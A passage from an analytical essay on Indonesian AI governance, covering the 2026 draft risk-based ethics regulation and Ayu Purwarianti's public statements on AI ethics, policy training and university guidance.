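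The draft dated 27 January 2026 is more practical. Audria Putri (2026), in *Indonesian Ethics On Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary, describes three levels of risk:

| Level | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Threatens users' safety and human rights | Real-time facial recognition in public without a legal basis; social scoring |
| High | Uses specific personal data, or may significantly affect rights, safety or sensitive services | Systems using health, biometric or children's data |
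| Low | Little or no threat to rights or public safety | Chatbots giving office hours; most shopping recommendations |

Health, education and essential public services all count as sensitive. Much of the AI that BPPT wanted in its first three priority areas, including software that sorts students or helps diagnose patients, would therefore fall into the high-risk level. In 2020 BPPT had treated these areas as opportunities in one chapter and discussed ethics in another, without saying which uses needed more care.

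Under the draft, companies would assess their own systems for bias, privacy and accountability. Ministries would handle complaints and report regularly on their sectors, and one ministry would run a combined monitoring system. Ministries, agencies and sector bodies would have two years to prepare. The monitoring rules would not apply to sensitive matters of defence and security, or to non-commercial research and testing.

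The draft has a stronger legal form than the 2020 proposal but a weaker enforcer. BPPT's ethics commission could have investigated and punished violations. The draft instead lets the communications ministry set up a National AI Ethics Forum to help with coordination, and Putri notes that the draft imposes no full licensing or sanctions regime. Her summary lists no penalty even for uses in the unacceptable category. The commission came from a science law and was to enforce a research code, while the new monitoring rules exclude non-commercial research and focus on systems in use.

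A gentler start has some merit, because self-assessment costs less than licensing and a ministry still learning about AI could easily write bad technical rules. But a company has an obvious interest in rating its own system as low-risk, and without sanctions, little stops it from doing so.

### Still a draft in late 2026

Deputy communications minister Nezar Patria called for a human in the loop of agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), according to VOI's *Deepfake Getting More Sophisticated*. He said the ethical approach to AI is no longer voluntary, as it was in the technology's early days. That was premature as a description of Indonesian law, because the government was still preparing both the roadmap and the ethics rules in July 2026, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026).

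It was still preparing the ethics rules in September. In ANTARA News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026), Patria explains that the roadmap, now dated 2026–2029, covers a short period because with a policy of up to ten years, "we might not be able to make changes quickly enough". By that reasoning, a 25-year strategy was a mistake, at least in its details. Patria's example of a development nobody had foreseen was generative AI, and BPPT finished its text more than two years before ChatGPT made generative AI widely known.

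On 17 November 2026 a parliamentary commission proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme, according to Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*. The commission's deputy chair, Dave Laksono, said that Indonesia had no AI law and was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore. Bob Hasan, who chairs the legislation body, said the bill could go on the short-term list if the required academic study was ready, and otherwise on the medium-term list. The commission was still busy with other bills, including the cybersecurity law that BPPT had called for in 2020.

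On 23 November, *В Индонезии формируют национальную модель управления ИИ* (2026), from the Russian computing publisher Открытые системы, still described the risk-based rules as a draft. By early December, there was no indication that the president had signed the roadmap or the ethics regulation.

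## What Purwarianti has said in public about AI and policy

While the government was still working on its AI rules, Purwarianti spoke about AI to academics, officials and people interested in public communication, and she helped write a guide for universities. She is not known to have publicly explained or assessed the strategy itself, although she may have done so in a 2020 webinar or at a KORIKA event. Neither her general remarks about AI nor Hammam Riza's frequent comments on the strategy as KORIKA's chair are evidence of what she thinks of it.

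### The ITB forum in 2023

On 27 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, ITB's Professors' Forum discussed the evolution, opportunities and risks of generative AI. Permana (2023) reported on the discussion for the university's website in *ITB Professors' Forum*. One of the two speakers, Bambang Trilaksono, had been in the strategy's research group. He explained the difference between discriminative AI, which sorts data into categories, and generative AI, which uses the structure of existing data to produce new data.

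Purwarianti, the other speaker, said that AI will always have destructive potential if people manage it badly. She thought the biggest risk was its direct or indirect effect on every part of life, including politics, social structures, the economy and science. This doesn't explain how the harm would come about, so it gives little idea of what she would have regulated first.

She wanted a framework for managing AI based on six ethical foundations: usefulness, safety and security, accountability, fairness, competence, and governance control. Permana does not explain any of them. Competence is the least common in such lists. The IEEE, an engineers' association, uses it in its principles to mean the knowledge and skill people need to operate a system safely, and she may have meant the same.

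She also said that the European Union had classified large language models, including ChatGPT, as "high risk" on 24 February 2023. This is wrong as quoted, because the EU's AI Act was still a draft. She may have been thinking of a proposal that month by leading members of the European Parliament to put some text-generating systems in the high-risk category. The final law, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and applies the high-risk label mainly to particular uses, such as recruitment. Her words passed through a reporter and a translator, so the mistake may not be hers.

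She concluded that Indonesia, too, would soon have to "decide our stance towards the development of AI". She was comparing Indonesia with Europe on the regulation of generative models, which few people outside the field had heard of in 2020. Her remark therefore does not show that she thought BPPT's principles for AI, published less than three years earlier, were inadequate.

### Training officials in AI ethics

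Her next traceable statements come from a training course for policymakers that ran from November 2023 to March 2024. The course was part of FAIR Forward, a programme that the German development agency GIZ runs for Germany's development ministry in seven African and Asian countries. GIZ and Bappenas' handbook on the course, *Buku Panduan Pelatihan Kecerdasan Artifisial (KA) untuk Pemangku Kebijakan* (2024), describes how it worked.

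Bappenas, the planning agency, chose the participants. Most were officials in the second and third echelons of the civil service, who have some authority over how policy is carried out, and a few came from universities and civil-society groups. The course began with two days in Bandung, where speakers had about an hour each to cover five modules. Five online classes followed over about three months. At the closing event in Bali, participants designed policies for electronic government, finance, and education and research. According to BMZ Digital.Global, 23 policymakers took part.

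Purwarianti taught the second half of the last module, "Building a Responsible AI Ecosystem". As GIZ and Bappenas describe it, the session had three parts:

1. Bring together government, industry, universities, the public and the media. This is BPPT's "quadruple helix" with the media added.
2. Map these groups, their roles and how much influence each has.
3. Write policies and regulations that support ethical AI, using practical examples and the standards of international organisations.

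She was not one of the handbook's six authors, so this summary shows what she taught but not her exact words. The suggested discussion question was whom people can trust with AI and which instruments would support its responsible use.

One participant said that most AI problems seemed to be about bias, and that officials had only checklists for assessing it, without a well-organised community behind them. A system could pass every item and still be unusable. The handbook does not record Purwarianti's answer to this objection, which is a serious one for any approach that relies on lists of principles, including the strategy's and her own.

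GIZ and Bappenas recommend the strategy as the basic framework for the course's module on technology policy, but the speaker on that subject was Matheace Ramaputra, listed under KORIKA. Explaining the strategy would therefore have been more his job than Purwarianti's. Alia Yofira Karunian, who had criticised the strategy in 2020, led the online class on gender and AI. Three of Purwarianti's colleagues from Prosa.ai ran a workshop on preparing language data, including data for Indonesia's regional languages.

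The handbook lists Purwarianti as Prosa.ai's co-founder and doesn't mention ITB, whereas BPPT's credits for the strategy listed her under ITB and didn't mention Prosa.ai. The affiliation matters a little more here because she was advising officials on a field in which her company sells products, but nothing in the description of her session favours the company.

BMZ Digital.Global quotes her as saying that "concerns of efficiency and innovation" had dominated the conversation about AI for too long, and that technology is a means of improving the lives of all Indonesians. She added that training policymakers lays the groundwork for AI that serves people. In these remarks she puts people's welfare ahead of efficiency but does not commit to any particular rule. They appear in the funder's own publicity, where the other speakers say much the same.

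### The guide for universities

Purwarianti also co-wrote Kemendikbudristek's *Panduan Penggunaan Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) pada Pembelajaran di Perguruan Tinggi* (2024), the education ministry's guide to using generative AI in university teaching. The ministry's directorate for learning and student affairs coordinated the work. Universitas Gunadarma, which had a lecturer on the team, lists seven authors, two from the directorate and five from universities. Purwarianti was the only one from ITB.

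*Panduan Penggunaan Generative Artificial Intelligence pada Pembelajaran di Perguruan Tinggi* (Juliandi, Munadi and colleagues, 2025), apparently a later version from the new higher education ministry, lists eleven authors, with Purwarianti tenth. The four added names come first and include Nizam, evidently the former director general of higher education who had reviewed the strategy. As with the strategy, the list does not show which passages she wrote.

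The guide's ethical aims are integrity, data security and privacy, transparency, and inclusiveness. The last three are close to conditions in the strategy. Integrity is new, and is an obvious addition for universities because students can hand in a chatbot's work as their own.

The guide deals with a different problem from the one her working group had in 2020. Chapter 4 was mostly about training people to build AI or work with it professionally, while the guide is for lecturers and students in any subject, most of whom will never build an AI system, though many already use one.

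### The August 2025 slides

Purwarianti gives the fullest account of her own position in the slide deck *AI For Humanity*, whose subtitle is about building a bridge between AI and public awareness of communication. The deck is on the website of LSPR, a communication school in Jakarta, so she probably presented it to communication students or professionals. It does not name the event or mention the strategy. Another speaker's slides from the same month, LSPR's *Masa Depan AI Indonesia* (2025), include one on strengthening the strategy through the national roadmap. If the two spoke at the same event, the strategy was evidently the other speaker's subject.

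Purwarianti builds her argument one step at a time:

1. Developers feed data into a machine-learning algorithm, which produces a generative model.
2. The data are "not value-free" (*tidak bebas nilai*), so the model is not value-free either.
3. The data can contain errors, so the model can be wrong.
4. The model produces text one word at a time. After a marker for the start of a text it gives "Indonesia", after "Indonesia" it gives "Emas", and after "Emas" it gives "2045".
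5. A system that works like this is a "stochastic parrot".

*Indonesia Emas 2045* ("Golden Indonesia 2045") is the government's slogan for the centenary of independence. The term "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who used it for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to their meaning.

### Where the argument holds

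The second step is sound for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. If most of the texts describe nurses as women and engineers as men, the model will tend to do so too. In her example, a model would follow "Indonesia" with "Emas" ("golden") because Indonesian officials and newspapers have repeated the slogan so often. The slogan expresses a value judgment about the country's future, and the model would repeat it.

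The texts developers collect also matter. A model trained on little Indonesian text will rely more on what it has learned from other languages, mainly English, and may carry over assumptions that don't fit Indonesia. This is one reason the shortage of Indonesian data, a problem in her field, affects more than a model's grammar.

Her argument leaves out the training that follows this first stage, in which developers use examples of good answers, and often people's ratings of the model's replies or written principles. This further training can weaken a bias from the original data, or add a new one if the people who write the examples or rate the replies share a particular outlook. It strengthens her conclusion that no model is value-free, but a regulator who inspected only the original data would miss many of the developer's most deliberate choices about the model's values.

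The third step has a similar gap. Errors in the data do not always cause errors in the output, because a false claim may be rare among many correct ones. A model can also produce errors from correct data, by combining two true facts into a false statement or generating a plausible but nonexistent reference where it has no information. Her fourth step partly explains this, since a likely next word is not always a true one. Cleaner data would therefore reduce errors but not eliminate them.

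"Stochastic parrot" is the weakest part. The label is a useful warning to people who treat a chatbot as an authority, but it is out of date as a description of what current models can do. Developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and the models solve problems whose solutions were not in their training data. Someone who took the label literally would underestimate both the uses of AI and its risks.

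### Human-centred AI

Purwarianti then defines human-centred AI by its aim of improving human welfare. She says it should be transparent, explainable and accountable, fair and inclusive, safe and secure, and controlled by humans.

These principles are a reasonable response to the argument about data, though they don't follow from it. If a model can be wrong, people need to be able to check it and stop it. Fairness is harder, because if every model carries values, somebody has to decide which ones, and people in a country as varied as Indonesia will disagree. She does not say who should decide. Explainability is also hard to achieve in large models, because even their developers can explain only part of how a model reaches an answer.

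The deck ends with a communication strategy meant to build the public's trust, awareness and active participation. It has four messages:

- AI is a tool that serves people and makes tasks easier, faster and more efficient.
- Its principles are transparency, accountability, fairness, security and human oversight.
- People need to know its risks and limitations.
- They should use it properly and ethically, so as to manage the risks and get the most benefit.

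The aim of building trust conflicts somewhat with the first half of the deck, which gives good reasons for caution. The third message partly resolves this conflict if communicators give it as much weight as the first. Trust is only worth building in systems that deserve it, and a campaign cannot establish which ones do. The fourth message is that users should act responsibly, although developers and companies control many of the risks she describes.

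### Compared with the strategy's principles

Most of her principles also appear in the strategy's ethics chapter, though BPPT gives more space to privacy, data quality and the environment, none of which is a heading in her slides. UNESA's *Stranas KA*, a university's English summary of the strategy, presents benefit to humanity as its primary principle, which is nearly Purwarianti's formulation. But BPPT derives its policy from Pancasila and the constitution, while she begins with how a model works and does not mention Pancasila.

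BPPT is more precise than Purwarianti about human control, distinguishing three arrangements for supervision. Purwarianti writes "controlled by humans" in Indonesian on one slide and "human oversight" in English on another, although oversight can mean much less than control.

Both lists use terms that were already common in international guidelines by 2020, and a speaker with no connection to the strategy could have given much the same list. The overlap is therefore not a sign that she shaped the ethics chapter.
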